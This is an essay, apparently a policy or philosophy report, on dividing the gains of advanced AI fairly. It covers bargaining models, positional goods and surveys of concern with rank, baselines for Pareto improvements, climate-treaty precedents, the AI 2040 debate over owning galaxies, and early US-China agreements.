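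If many linear groups compete, a satiable group ends up more satisfied than any of them. Suppose the satiable group needs 1% of the resources, and ten linear groups, each of which considers the others' projects worthless, split the remaining 99% equally. The satiable group gets everything it wants, while each linear group gets 9.9% of the resources it wants. But each linear group also has about ten times as many resources as the satiable group, so it may have more power.

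Saving could widen that gap without any deal. If wealth earns 5% a year, a family that spends 4% of its wealth each year will have 2.7 times as much after a century, and one that spends only 1% will have about 50 times as much. Forethought notes that people who care about the distant future have a reason to save more, and so might end up owning most of the world. Satiable people could live well in such a world, but only if it meets Drexler's condition that the poor can defend themselves against the rich.

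The percentages are also misleading, because they measure how close people are to their ideal, not how much they care about the remaining gap. Giving up 0.01% of the reachable universe means losing two million galaxies. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that the reachable stars could support about 10^35 human lives, so a total utilitarian could see that 0.01% as 10^31 lives that never happen. For someone who wants a pleasant life on Earth, falling 0.01% short of their ideal might mean an hour of toothache a year.

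Modest ideals also score well without any effort. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a digital mind whose only wish, that at least fourteen stars exist, is already 100% satisfied. A planner trying to maximise the average percentage could do so most easily by creating billions of such minds.

This problem arises in MacAskill and Moorhouse's example of someone who divides their confidence equally between one unbounded moral view and two bounded ones. The common-sense utopia's average score is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) ÷ 3 = 0.53, so the person should prefer it to a gamble with a 50% chance of the best future and a 50% chance of extinction. But this result depends on giving the best future a score of 1 on every view, a choice they call arbitrary. If the common-sense utopia instead scored 0.8 on every view, the best future would score 1 on the bounded views and 8,000 on the unbounded one. Its average score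 would be about 2,667, so even a 1% chance of it would beat the guaranteed utopia.

MacAskill and Moorhouse find it especially implausible to set every view's best future at 1. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe humanity could affect was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. If every view's best future is set at 1, that discovery should have cut the weight of unbounded views to less than a billionth of what it was before, although the views themselves hadn't changed. The methods they find more plausible give unbounded views more at stake. This makes "everyone gets 99%" a poor test of fairness between people with different kinds of value, though each of them can still use it to judge whether a deal is worth accepting.

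### Bargaining before or after getting rich

The same person can ask for very different things depending on when they bargain. Forethought makes this point about Nash bargaining, a standard model in which the parties choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains. Each party measures its gain from its disagreement point, which is what it gets if bargaining fails.

Suppose P wants a long, comfortable life, which takes almost no resources and is worth 9 to her. She would also like to own galaxies. Owning all of them would be worth another 1, and owning a fraction x of them would be worth x. L wants only galaxies, and owning all of them would be worth 1 to L. If they fail to agree, nobody gets any galaxies.

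- **Before P is rich:** without a deal, P gets neither the comfortable life nor any galaxies, so her disagreement point is 0. The product of the gains is (9 + x)(1 − x), which is highest when x = 0. P gets her comfortable life and L gets every galaxy.
- **After P is rich:** P already has the comfortable life, so her disagreement point is 9. She can gain only x, and the product is x(1 − x), which is highest when x = 0.5. P and L get half of the galaxies each.

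P has the same values before and after she becomes rich. Before she is rich, she has so much to gain from any deal that the model assigns all the galaxies to L. Once her comfort is secure, galaxies are the only thing left to bargain over. P gets 90% of everything she could ever want from the early deal and 95% from the late one, so the delay looks unimportant by that measure, but L loses half of the universe because of it.

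Parties with linear aims therefore have a reason to make deals while other people are still poor enough to be won over by the offer of a comfortable life. Those people may do better to wait if they are sure of getting rich anyway. If they aren't sure, the early offer could be well worth taking, even if they later wish they had asked for more.

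## What does abundance offer people who care about relative position?

Even an economy large enough to give everyone a comfortable life can't put everyone in the top tenth. The economist Fred Hirsch argued in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) that growth therefore helps with only part of what people want. Output can keep rising with productivity in what he called the material economy, but supply can hardly grow in the positional economy. Hirsch never defined a positional good precisely, but Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs the idea as a scarce good whose supply can't be increased much, at least for some years, without lowering its quality.

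Supply can be fixed for several reasons. Nobody can produce another Rembrandt or another stretch of natural coast. A status symbol stops working once everyone has one. Crowds spoil other goods, such as a quiet suburb or a holiday spot people love because few others have found it. Several people can share leadership, but Hirsch thought they would enjoy it less than leading alone. And nobody can have power over others unless someone is subject to it.

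When more people can afford things whose supply can't grow, those things get crowded or people compete harder for them. If a hundred families want ten houses by the sea and every family's income rises a thousandfold, the ten richest families still get the houses, at about a thousand times the price. Employers filling top jobs ask for more qualifications, so people study longer to win the same number of posts. Hirsch expected growth to disappoint people because the better it met their basic needs, the more they would want things it couldn't supply.

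His political conclusion was almost the opposite of Drexler's. As long as growth improved everyone's life, people had less reason to argue about who got what. Once they mostly wanted positional goods, he thought these arguments would return and "displace Smithian harmony by Hobbesian strife", meaning that conflict would replace the mutual gains Adam Smith saw in trade.

### Status, access and fear

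There are at least three reasons to mind a rival's lead, and abundance affects each differently. In Drexler's case, A and B start with 50 sacks each, and growth leaves A with 90,000 and B with 10,000.

B may want status, and so dislike ranking below A no matter what either of them can buy. More grain for both doesn't help with that unless the gap between them narrows.

B may instead want a particular beach and not care how A is doing. Tyssedal stresses that people value many of Hirsch's goods for their own sake, including access to the sea. B needs to be richer than A only because the beach goes to the highest bidder. When each had 50 sacks, B had a fair chance of getting it. Now B is 200 times richer, but A can bid nine times as much as B and takes the beach. A second beach just as good would solve the problem, as would a rule that keeps beaches public. Advanced technology might supply some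 substitutes, though probably not for a place that people value for its history.

Or B may fear domination, which Drexler hopes to prevent with strong defences. If those defences worked, B could accept being poorer. Negotiators who treated all three motives as envy would overlook two problems they might be able to solve.

### How much growth makes up for a lower position?

A simple model can show when growth compensates for falling behind. Suppose B puts weight b on holdings relative to A's and weight 1 − b on B's own holdings, both in logs. If B's holdings grow g-fold while B's position relative to A falls r-fold, B's utility changes by:

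(1 − b) ln g − b ln r

B gains only if b is below ln g ÷ (ln g + ln r). In Drexler's 90–10 split, g is 200 and r is 9, so the limit is 5.30 ÷ (5.30 + 2.20) = 0.71. The table shows the limit for other shares and growth rates when each side again starts with 50 sacks.

| B's share of the new total | 10-fold growth | 1000-fold growth | Millionfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
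| 1% | B loses at any b | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| 0.1% | B loses at any b | 0.09 | 0.52 |

Growth raises the limit on b, but with sharply diminishing effect. To make up for a ninefold fall in position, B's holdings have to grow more than ninefold if b is 0.5, and about 390 million-fold if b is 0.9. Even if the total grew 3 × 10^33-fold, enough to use all the starlight humanity could ever reach, a 10% share would satisfy B only if b were below about 0.97. Someone with b = 1 never gains from a deal that lowers their position.

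The lower rows matter for the deals that give people with modest wants 1% of the universe or less. These deals assume that such people don't mind others having the rest. Even a moderate concern with position could make so small a share unacceptable to them, unless they don't compare themselves with the people who get the rest because those people are too far away or too different.

### How much do people care about rank?

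The best-known survey of how much people care about relative position is Sara Solnick and David Hemenway's *Is More Always Better?* (1998). They asked 257 students, staff and faculty at Harvard's School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In one, they would earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000. In the other, they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the first world, giving up half their income to be ahead. Position mattered most for attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least for holidays.

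In the model, choosing the first world halves a person's income but quadruples their relative position, which is worthwhile only if b is above 0.33. Two more recent surveys asked similar questions of larger groups, Americans in *Levels and Subjects* (Mageli, 2021) and Germans in *Revisiting Positional Choice* (Behringer, Endres and van Treeck, 2024).

| Survey | People | World where you are ahead | World where you are richer | Chose to be ahead | Value of b above which being ahead is better |
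|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solnick and Hemenway | 257 | $50,000 a year; others $25,000 | $100,000; others $200,000 | about 50% | 0.33 |
| Mageli | 1,119 | $1,700 a month; others $1,400 | $2,000; others $2,300 | 43% | 0.33 |
| Behringer and colleagues | 1,552 | €3,000 a month; others €2,000 | €4,000; others €6,000 | 33% | 0.26 |

(Mageli also used amounts two and four times as large. The 43% covers all three versions.)

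Mageli added a third world in which everyone earned $1,700 a month. A quarter of participants chose it, giving up $300 a month without getting ahead of anyone. The model doesn't account for these people, because in it being ahead is better than being equal. They might well object to a 90–10 split too, but an equal split would satisfy them, whereas someone who wants to be ahead would hold out for more than half.

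The German survey also covered other goods. Only 16% chose the relative advantage for debt, and a child's IQ was the only item for which more people chose the relative advantage than the absolute one. People who said they often compared themselves with others were more likely to choose the relative advantage for every item except debt, which suggests that the questions measure roughly what they are meant to.

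*Do You Prefer Having More or More than Others?* (Grolleau and Saïd, 2008) reported results from France that were mostly consistent with those from Harvard. Most goods seem to be partly positional. *How much do we care about absolute versus relative income and consumption* (Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman, 2005) found that people cared about having more than others even for holidays and insurance, and about absolute amounts even for cars and houses. People also differ a lot in how much they care about rank. Among the 1,068 Australian students surveyed in *Economic Choices and Status* (Mujcic and Frijters, 2010), men, migrants and students from wealthy families gave rank more weight, and some students would have needed their income to triple to make up for a fall in rank.

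### Can we trust the answers?

Nobody in these surveys lost income, and few people like to admit to envy. In *Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?*, Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2025) tried to address this reluctance in a study of 4,934 Americans. Each option specified the participant's income, the average income and what other people believed the participant earned. Some participants chose for themselves. Others predicted which option most people would choose and earned a bonus if they were right, so they could reveal an unflattering preference without admitting it was theirs.

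The method made a large difference. People who chose for themselves preferred, on average, that others think them poorer. In the version with a bonus, the preference reversed, and the answers implied that people would give up 0.26% of their income to seem 1% richer. They also implied that people would give up 0.16% to make everyone else 1% poorer, which corresponds to a b of about 0.16 in the model. This is an average, and some participants would have paid to make others richer, perhaps because rich neighbours can fund better schools and parks.

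The bonus rewards people for guessing what others want, so it doesn't establish what they want themselves. The researchers assume that participants project their own wishes onto others, but they also cite earlier work in which most people thought others cared more about status than they themselves did. If these participants thought so too, the 0.16 figure could be too high.

Experiments with real money suggest that people do want to have what others can't. In *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, Imas and Madarász (2023) asked people how much they would pay for a specially designed T-shirt. When the experimenters announced that they would bar some people at random from buying one, the rest offered nearly 50% more. In an anonymous online version with an art print, the median offer rose by 50% when 40 out of 100 people would be unable to buy. These buyers weren't showing off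 to anyone, and they couldn't infer anything about the print's quality from a random exclusion.

Some people will even pay to make others do worse. *Competitive Preferences and Status as an Incentive* describes an experiment in which participants did a task for a flat wage, so a higher rank earned them no extra money. Some still paid to sabotage other people's output or to inflate their own.

The stakes in these experiments were small, and a person who pays extra for an exclusive T-shirt might not give up much of a fortune to stay ahead. Overall, the evidence suggests that people care moderately about position on average, and that a minority care much more. An average b of 0.16 is far below the 0.71 limit for Drexler's 90–10 split, so most people would probably see that split as a large gain.

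Concern with relative position also affects whether A would try to grab 90%. In Drexler's thousandfold case, A needed a 92% chance of success. That threshold falls to 87% with b = 0.16 and 80% with b = 0.33, but to 25% with b = 0.9. The average citizen's concern with rank therefore weakens Drexler's argument only slightly, while a very competitive leader's could defeat it. People who have competed their way to the top of a government or company may well care about rank more than most.

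### Ways to reduce the conflict

The model supports Drexler's hope that high living standards reduce concern with rank, as long as b stays the same. But b might rise with wealth if people's desire for position is satisfied more slowly than their other wants. Mageli found a small effect in this direction. When the monthly incomes on offer were around $8,000, 45% of people chose to be ahead, compared with 40% when they were around $2,000. For college admission test scores, however, higher numbers made people slightly less positional. A fourfold difference in hypothetical income is also weak evidence about the effect of a thousandfold difference in real income.

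In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects comparative desires to matter more as AI makes ordinary goods cheap. In 2022, the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the ratio was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. This fits Hirsch's prediction, though rich people may spend more on these things simply because they enjoy them. Imas also describes an experiment on art prints in which exclusivity raised the value of human-made work by 44% and of AI-generated work by only 21%, apparently because people felt that AI could always make more. Imas considers this good news for jobs, since rich people would keep paying for human work. Competition for status could also shift to human time and attention, which AI can't multiply.

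People might also gain status by competing in many separate fields. If ten friends each care only about the hobby they are best at, all ten can be first. Many people already compare themselves mainly with others in their own occupation. But the friends gain only because each cares less about the other nine hobbies. If all ten care equally about every hobby, each first place still leaves nine people below it. People also can't easily ignore a ranking by wealth or power when those at the top can outbid or command everyone else. Separate fields can help people who want status, but they do little for someone who wants the beach or fears a richer neighbour.

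Rivals might also agree to limit what they spend on status. *Stratified Utopia* points out that when two parties both spend resources to outrank each other, they can end up poorer with the same ranking, so negotiators would have reason to prevent it. If A and B spend 2,000 and 1,000 sacks on their houses, each could spend half as much and A would still have the grander house. Such an agreement is hard to keep, because B could then move ahead by spending a little over 1,000. It also preserves A's lead, so B may refuse it if B hopes to catch up.

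In *Are Positional Externalities Different?*, the economist Robert Frank proposes another remedy, a tax modelled on pollution charges. Taxing the grandest houses would discourage owners from competing to outdo each other, without requiring them to trust each other. Citizens of one country could vote for such a tax, but rival states have no government above them to impose one.

Limits on competition also save effort without creating more of what people compete for. Tyssedal imagines ten people competing for three good jobs, which go to the three with the most education. If everyone studied less, seven people would still miss out. If everyone had the same education, employers would need some other way to choose, and the same people might still miss out.

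*Stratified Utopia* adds that status depends more on price than on quantity. Rich people don't show off by owning the most possessions by weight, and distant galaxies would be cheap per star. Status-seekers might therefore leave those galaxies to people with linear values and compete for things near the Earth. This seems plausible, and it would remove one obstacle to dividing up the universe. But it would concentrate the competition on the coasts, old cities and works of art that people with modest, local values also want. Someone who would be happy with 1% of all resources could still lose the best part of that 1% to a status-seeker.

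### Should positional wants count?

Some moral philosophers would leave positional wants out of the calculation. The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi thought preferences arising from envy or malice should carry no weight. John Stuart Mill held that society may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others, and hurt feelings about a neighbour's success don't seem to be the kind of harm he meant.

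Frank accepts Mill's test but argues that many positional harms pass it, because they impose large, tangible costs that people can't easily avoid. For example, if other parents bid up the price of houses near good schools, a family that doesn't join in has to send its children to a worse school, even if it envies no one.

Concern with rank may have begun as a way to avoid such losses. Frank (2005) suggests that some food was always available in early famines, and that it went to people who had relatively more while others starved. Those who cared most about their relative holdings were therefore more likely to survive. If a settlement guaranteed that nobody could go hungry or be conquered, this reason for caring about rank would disappear, although people might still care about it. That seems to justify prioritizing the practical losses and the fear of domination over the wish to look down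 on others.

In the two-person model, if A and B have the same b, whatever A gains from being ahead, B loses from being behind. The relative terms cancel, so a planner who adds up utilities would choose the same division whether or not they counted rank.

A Pareto improvement doesn't allow this cancelling, because A and B each have a veto. If A cares only about relative position, A can veto any deal that lets B catch up, however much richer it makes them both. If B also cares only about relative position, any change in the ratio of their holdings makes one of them worse off, and growth that keeps the ratio the same benefits neither. They therefore have no Pareto improvements available at any level of wealth.

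Drexler's definition of Paretotopia requires only that almost everyone be better off, so an outcome can meet it while leaving a few people who care about relative position dissatisfied. Accepting that may be right, but it requires a moral argument for discounting what these people want, because they are worse off by their own judgement. If one of them commands an army, the others may also have to offer that person something they can easily give up but that still confers rank, such as a title or first choice of land on Earth.

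## Better off than what? How the starting point shapes the settlement

The right to refuse any deal that leaves you worse off protects what you already have, so it is worth most to those who start with the most. Suppose A now has 90 sacks of grain and B has 10, and 30 of A's sacks come from land that A's family once seized from B's. Growth is about to raise the total to 10,000 sacks. Drexler suggested ending poverty while leaving relative wealth unchanged, and A similarly proposes to keep the present proportions, which would give A 9,000 sacks and B 1,000.

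| Baseline | A's sacks | B's sacks | A's gain from the proposal | B's gain from the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present holdings | 90 | 10 | +8,910 | +990 |
| No deal | 7,200 | 800 | +1,800 | +200 |
| Equal shares | 5,000 | 5,000 | +4,000 | −4,000 |
| Holdings corrected for the seizure | 6,000 | 4,000 | +3,000 | −3,000 |

(Without a deal, A and B would fight, destroy a fifth of the grain and expect to divide the rest 90–10. The last row assumes that B's claim to 30% of today's grain grows with the total.)

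The same division leaves B a hundred times richer than today but 4,000 sacks poorer than under an equal split. A and B can agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether B gains, because they may measure the gain from different starting points.

Present holdings are the easiest baseline to check, but they leave most of the division undecided when the growth is this large. Guaranteeing A and B what they have now takes 100 sacks and leaves 9,900 to divide. The rule that nobody may lose protects A's 90 sacks but gives A no claim to 90% of the growth, so A needs some other argument for keeping a 90% share.

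The no-deal baseline matters most for predicting whether B will sign. If B expected to win 30% of the grain left after a fight, or 2,400 sacks, B would have reason to refuse 1,000. Under this baseline, stronger parties get more, including those better able to make threats.

Equal shares already use up the whole 10,000 sacks, so if A and B care only about grain, any other division makes one of them worse off. The baseline then settles the division, and A and B can gain further only by trading different things. Equality seems a natural starting point for something nobody made or owns, such as the light of a distant star, but it is harder to defend for a factory that someone built.

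Correcting for past wrongs requires agreement about history and how a debt grows. If A returned only 30 sacks, B would have 40 today and would still gain from a share of 1,000. If the debt has grown with the economy, B is owed 3,000 sacks more than A is offering. Governments have often avoided the question by compensating whoever held the legal title. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, it set aside £20 million for slave owners and nothing for the people they had enslaved.

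### Sen's objection and Buchanan's reply

The economist Amartya Sen wrote in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that a society could be Pareto efficient and still be "perfectly disgusting". If some people live in luxury while others starve, and nobody can feed the starving without taking something from the rich, the arrangement is efficient. Sen added that if saving Rome from burning would have made the emperor Nero feel worse off, letting him burn it would have been efficient too.

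Pareto wanted to avoid weighing one person's gain against another's loss, but anyone who refuses to make such comparisons has no way to object to a lopsided distribution once nothing is going to waste. Abundance makes the problem less severe, because nobody has to take A's 90 sacks to feed B. But the problem returns once A owns 9,000 of the 10,000 sacks, because every transfer to B is then a loss for A.

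James Buchanan, another economist, argued in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975) that people should nonetheless start from where they are, though he didn't claim that present holdings were just. He reasoned that people disagree about justice, so someone would have to impose any other starting point by force, and that the only reliable evidence of an improvement is that everyone agrees to it.

Buchanan's method still allows for redistribution. He imagined people without laws who spend effort seizing and guarding goods until they reach a rough balance of strength. They then agree on property rights so that they can stop spending that effort. If the balance later shifts, those with large legal claims may give some up voluntarily. Suppose A legally owns 90 sacks but would expect to keep only 60 if order broke down. A is then better off giving B 20 sacks and keeping 70 than risking a breakdown.

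This makes Buchanan's baseline depend on what would happen without a deal, which is worrying if machines replace workers and soldiers. Poor people have often won concessions because the rich needed them to work and fight. If A no longer needs B for either, A may have little reason to give up anything, and Buchanan's method would give B less even though the total to be shared would be at its largest.

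### When is it rational to prefer what exists?

People tend to favour an option more when they learn it is the existing one. Psychologists call this status quo bias, and economists usually treat it as a mistake. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, argues that it is sometimes fully rational.

A common way to check for an irrational preference for the status quo is the Reversal Test, which Bostrom and Ord proposed in 2006. Someone who opposes both raising and lowering something should be able to explain why its present level happens to be best. Good explanations include the burden of switching and uncertainty about the alternative.

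The test gives different results for old and new property. Someone who wants land ownership to become neither more nor less equal can point out that people have built their lives around their homes and farms, and that upheaval is harmful. Nobody has built a life around a distant galaxy, so dividing galaxies equally would cause no such upheaval.

Nebel also defends some preferences that don't rest on switching costs. He draws on the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who held that we have reason to preserve valuable things that exist, even when we could replace them with something as good or better. In the Bible, Job loses his ten children and later has ten more. However good the later children are, he still has reason to wish that the first ten had lived. Nebel thinks we can have the same kind of reason to preserve works of art, cultures and institutions, though other reasons may outweigh it and it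 doesn't justify preserving existing injustices.

This is a reason to let B keep an old family house when a settlement offers a better one. It is a much weaker reason to let A keep a 90% share, because a percentage of total wealth isn't an object of value in the way that a child or a cathedral is. So the best case for favouring the status quo supports letting people keep particular things they cherish, but gives little support to preserving their rank in the distribution of wealth.

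Negotiators may also have to accommodate less reasonable attachments. Nebel argues that if preferences can't be irrational in themselves, as many economists assume, we have no good basis for calling status quo bias irrational. Each party judges its own gains and losses, so if A hates losing a sack much more than A enjoys gaining one, that difference counts.

### The climate precedent

Climate policy is probably the closest real example of an attempt to design a huge settlement from which everyone gains. People who burn fossil fuels harm others without paying for it, so the world wastes resources, and ending that waste could in principle benefit everybody.

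In *Climate Matters* (2012), the philosopher John Broome called this possibility "efficiency without sacrifice". Suppose people today would have to give up 100 to cut emissions, and this would save later generations 300 in damage. People today could make the cuts and recover the 100 by investing less for the future. If that investment would have grown to 200, later generations would still gain 100, and nobody alive today would lose anything.

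Broome didn't think this was the best or fairest option. Later generations would be paying people to stop harming them, which those people ought to do anyway. He recommended it because governments had spent two decades asking for sacrifices and had made little progress. With the economist Duncan Foley, he later proposed a World Climate Bank to finance the transition by long-term borrowing.

The law professors Eric Posner and David Weisbach made a similar argument about countries in *Climate Change Justice* (2010). Under the principle they call "International Paretianism", a treaty must leave every state better off in its own judgment, because no state has to sign. They rejected the idea that past emissions oblige rich countries to bear most of the cost, arguing that many of the people responsible are dead and that few people knew of the harm for much of the time it was being done. They supported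 helping poor countries, but thought a climate treaty was a bad way to do it.

The relevant baseline is a future with unchecked warming. A country that expects to suffer badly gains a lot from a treaty and should be willing to pay for one, while a cold country that exports oil may need payment before it will join. Poor, hot countries could then end up paying richer ones to stop harming them. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who debated Weisbach in *Debating Climate Ethics* (2016), compared this to extortion.

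Paying polluters can also encourage pollution. Under a United Nations scheme, rich countries could meet their emissions targets by paying for cuts in poorer ones, and factories making refrigerants earned credits for destroying a waste gas called HFC-23. Michael Wara calculated in *Nature* in 2007 that these credits would bring in about €4.7 billion, for work that probably cost less than €100 million. Lambert Schneider later found evidence that some plants produced more of the gas when they could earn credits for destroying it. The scheme measured cuts against what each plant would otherwise have emitted, and the plants could influence that figure.

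Sometimes the beneficiaries don't pay. In 2007, Ecuador offered to leave the oil under part of Yasuní National Park in the ground if other countries gave it $3.6 billion, about half of what the oil was worth. It had received about $13 million by 2013, when the president abandoned the plan. Ten years later, Ecuadorians voted to stop the drilling even without compensation.

So the Paretian argument is better at explaining why states refuse to sign than at getting them to pay each other. A settlement over AI might do better, because growth from AI could fund the compensation. But a leading state could still demand payment for slowing down, and others would have reason to build up dangerous projects in order to be paid to stop.

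### The dispute over *AI 2040*

In 2026, writers on AI argued about baselines for a much larger stock. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a future in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, which it presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the project, everyone in this future receives a "citizen's dividend" that starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million by 2035. The essay mainly argues that powerful AI would create a surplus large enough to satisfy everyone.

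An epilogue and a supplement cover space settlement. The contributor explains that the team left this material out of the main text because describing auctions for galaxies might put off policymakers in Washington. The supplement, in a passage that Forethought quotes, proposes that the nightwatchman on each probe stop colonies from trying to "seize space resources that belong to others". The plan thus assumes that people can own resources in space before anyone has reached them.

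*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to how this ownership would work. According to the critic, a broad range of people receive claims to space resources, which they can then sell. Rich people buy these claims with assets on Earth, so wealth held before AGI turns into permanent ownership of galaxies. Everyone else becomes a permanent underclass, though a very rich one by today's standards, and the critic says the epilogue treats this outcome as tolerable.

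Equal claims could end up very unequal if people can sell them. As a rough estimate, twenty billion reachable galaxies divided among eight billion people is 2.5 each. If the galaxies together sold for as much as all the assets people own today, very roughly $500 trillion, each would cost $25,000. Someone with $25 million could then buy 1,000 galaxies from 400 people, each of whom would give up a whole share for $62,500. Each sale would be voluntary, so it could count as a Pareto improvement at the time.

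The critic would be grateful for the future in *AI 2040*, and places it between the 95th and 99th percentile of the outcomes they expect, but rejects the claim that its inequality is acceptable. If years of life are a linear want, someone with one galaxy may have to die about a thousand times sooner than someone with 1,000. The critic also thinks that if people expected wealth to be frozen, they would scramble for it one last time and oppose any safety measure that delayed their payday. And they expect politicians who repeat the claim to leave out the words "as long as everyone is rich".

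### Shares that nobody can sell

The critic first proposes giving everyone a share of space that they may not sell, lease for a thousand years or use as security for a loan. Many countries already ban the sale of organs, and Americans can't sign away their Social Security benefits. The critic contrasts this with Russia in the 1990s, where citizens received vouchers for shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and a few people took control of the economy.

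A ban would also block trades that people would be happy with after any amount of reflection. In the earlier example, H needed 1% of the universe to get everything it wanted, while L wanted as much as possible. If both start with half and neither can sell, H keeps 49% of the universe that it has no use for. The critic replies that almost everyone would find some use for their share, and that we already stop people from selling themselves into slavery, however willing they are. The slavery comparison is strongest for what someone needs for a long life, and seems much weaker for the last million stars in a galaxy.

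The second proposal would allocate space in stages. People would divide everything within 1,000 light years now, and later competitions or civic processes would assign each further shell of 1,000 light years. The first shell would contain roughly ten million stars, or one for every 800 people alive today, so early winners would have a tiny fraction of the total. Reaching the edge of the accessible universe would take more than 16 million rounds. The critic also mentions a simpler schedule from the *AI 2040* supplement. It would hand out a tenth of all resources immediately, another tenth after a hundred years, another after a thousand, and the rest in later rounds.

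Several commenters raised problems with these ideas:

- One thinks that inequality beyond a certain point feeds itself, because the rich use their property to get laws that take more from the poor. A ban on sales wouldn't prevent that.
- Another expects people to win later rounds by copying themselves or raising children who share their aims. The critic suggests treating all copies of a person as one claimant, and thinks that forcing children to share one's aims might violate their rights.
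- A third doubts that redistribution will stay politically impossible, as the critic assumes. People often defend inequality as a reward for work and talent, or oppose redistribution because they hope to be rich themselves one day. Both reasons would lose their force if AI did all the work.

Others question whether today's property rights would survive. *On owning galaxies* argues that an AI with humanity's interests at heart would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it took over. A reply says this assumes a kind of AI that companies aren't trying to build. A company's AI may instead follow its written specification, in which case property rights might well continue, though the reply defends this only as a possibility worth considering.

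LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that liberal institutions such as property rights and democracy should continue. It compares those who want a radical new system for AI to Karl Marx, who noticed real problems with industrial capitalism but wrongly concluded that only a new system could solve them. In the countries that industrialised first, liberal institutions supported growth and helped prevent the worst outcomes. Wages are now far higher than in Marx's time, and political power is more widely spread.

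That history is a good reason not to abolish property rights or elections during a crisis. It is weaker evidence that the same institutions would keep spreading wealth and power once most people's labour was no longer needed, since workers won higher wages and the vote partly by threatening to stop working. It also doesn't settle who should first own things that nobody owns yet, such as the stars, because a government can give each citizen an equal claim to them while respecting all existing property on Earth.

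### Deals before anyone knows who will win

Uncertainty can make powerful parties willing to accept more equal terms. Forethought's 2026 essay on early agreements gives an example in which the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. Each has a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage, after which the winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1.

With log utility, each side's gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × ln(10,000) + 0.5 × ln(1) = 4.6, the same as having 100 units for certain. An equal division gives each side 5,000 units, fifty times as much. The table shows the same calculation for other odds.

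| Stronger side's chance of winning | Least it would accept | Least the weaker side would accept | Most the weaker side could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,900 |
| 70% | 631 | 16 | 9,369 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,019 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 880 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 1 | 0 |

The stronger side would accept an equal split until its chance of winning passed about 92%. At 99%, it would give up no more than 880 units, and once it had won, it would have no selfish reason to give up anything. Forethought therefore thinks both sides should prefer an early deal to a late one. It adds that a world with two powers would be less concentrated and more morally diverse, which appeals to anyone unsure which values are right.

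The weaker side's minimum can also fall below what it has today. At odds of 90–10, an offer of 3 units is better for that side than no deal, even though it now holds 10. Requiring any deal to improve on present holdings would protect the weaker side here, whereas bargaining from the no-deal baseline might not.

The deal has to hold even after one side learns that it would have won. Forethought suggests that both sides could grow at the same pace and inspect each other, so that neither could gain a decisive lead by cheating once. They could install AI systems that would punish their own side for breaking the agreement, or jointly build a force to keep the peace. They could also limit how long the deal lasts. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody yet knew how valuable Antarctica's resources were. But if both sides know that a deal will soon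 expire, they have a reason to race for a stronger position before they renegotiate. Forethought is unsure whether such a deal could hold but is more hopeful than not.

Individuals could make bets of this kind too. Suppose Beth wants security and Bill wants as much of space as he can get. They could agree that Beth pays Bill if stars become privately owned by 2060, and Bill pays Beth if they don't. People could even bet on philosophy. Someone who would care much more about doing good if objective moral facts existed could arrange to receive money if a trusted AI eventually concluded that they do.

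How governments hand out the stars would affect what people could bet. In an auction, twice as much money buys twice as many stars, so present wealth carries over into space and people can bet with money they already have. If every citizen instead receives an equal "star credit" worth far more than their savings, a large bet would have to commit wealth they don't yet own. Courts in countries such as Britain and the United States generally won't enforce a promise to hand over income from a contract that doesn't exist yet.

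Forethought's main worry is that people will sign away enormous resources before they understand what they are worth, as many Russians did with their vouchers. It suggests several safeguards:

- People would have to show that they understand a deal before they could make it.
- Courts or AI arbitrators could cancel a deal that was clearly unwise given what people could have known at the time. Losing a fair bet wouldn't be enough.
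- Nobody could stake more than a fixed part of their future resources, such as 10%.
- Deals could cover who owns resources without settling how they will use them, or rules could ban harmful uses such as building weapons.

The cap seems the most robust of these because nobody has to judge who is wise. It is also a compromise with the critic's ban on sales. If H owned half the universe and could sell only a tenth of its share, L would end up with 55% instead of 99%, and H would still have 45% if it later found a use for the resources.

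None of these safeguards helps countries left out of the negotiations. If the United States and China divide all 10,000 units between them, they can both gain enormously while everyone else gets nothing. Forethought's general case for early deals requires that the deals hurt nobody else. Whether this deal hurts other countries depends on what they could have expected without it, which might be an equal share or nothing.

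### Parties with no starting point

Some of the people a settlement would affect most don't exist yet. We can't easily judge whether a deal leaves future people better off, partly because the deal affects which people are born. Large political changes alter who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations a different settlement would have produced a different population. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Someone born in 2200 to a family with no claim to space can't say that a fairer division would have given them more, because under that division they would probably never have been born.

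One answer is to ask whether each person has enough, or a fair share, instead of comparing their life with another they might have had. That gives future people a claim, but the claim depends on a theory of justice, which the appeal to Pareto improvements was supposed to make unnecessary. Another answer is to delay. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends putting off decisions about space and making new global arrangements explicitly temporary, which would leave later generations with something to decide.

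Animals alive today do have a baseline, but it is often terrible. A hen in a cage is no worse off under a settlement that leaves her there. Most chickens raised for meat live for only a few weeks, so almost none of the chickens it affects would be alive when people signed the agreement. Humans who care about animals can bargain for them, as Victoria did when she persuaded Paul to give up meat, but the animals then get only as much protection as their human allies want and can negotiate.

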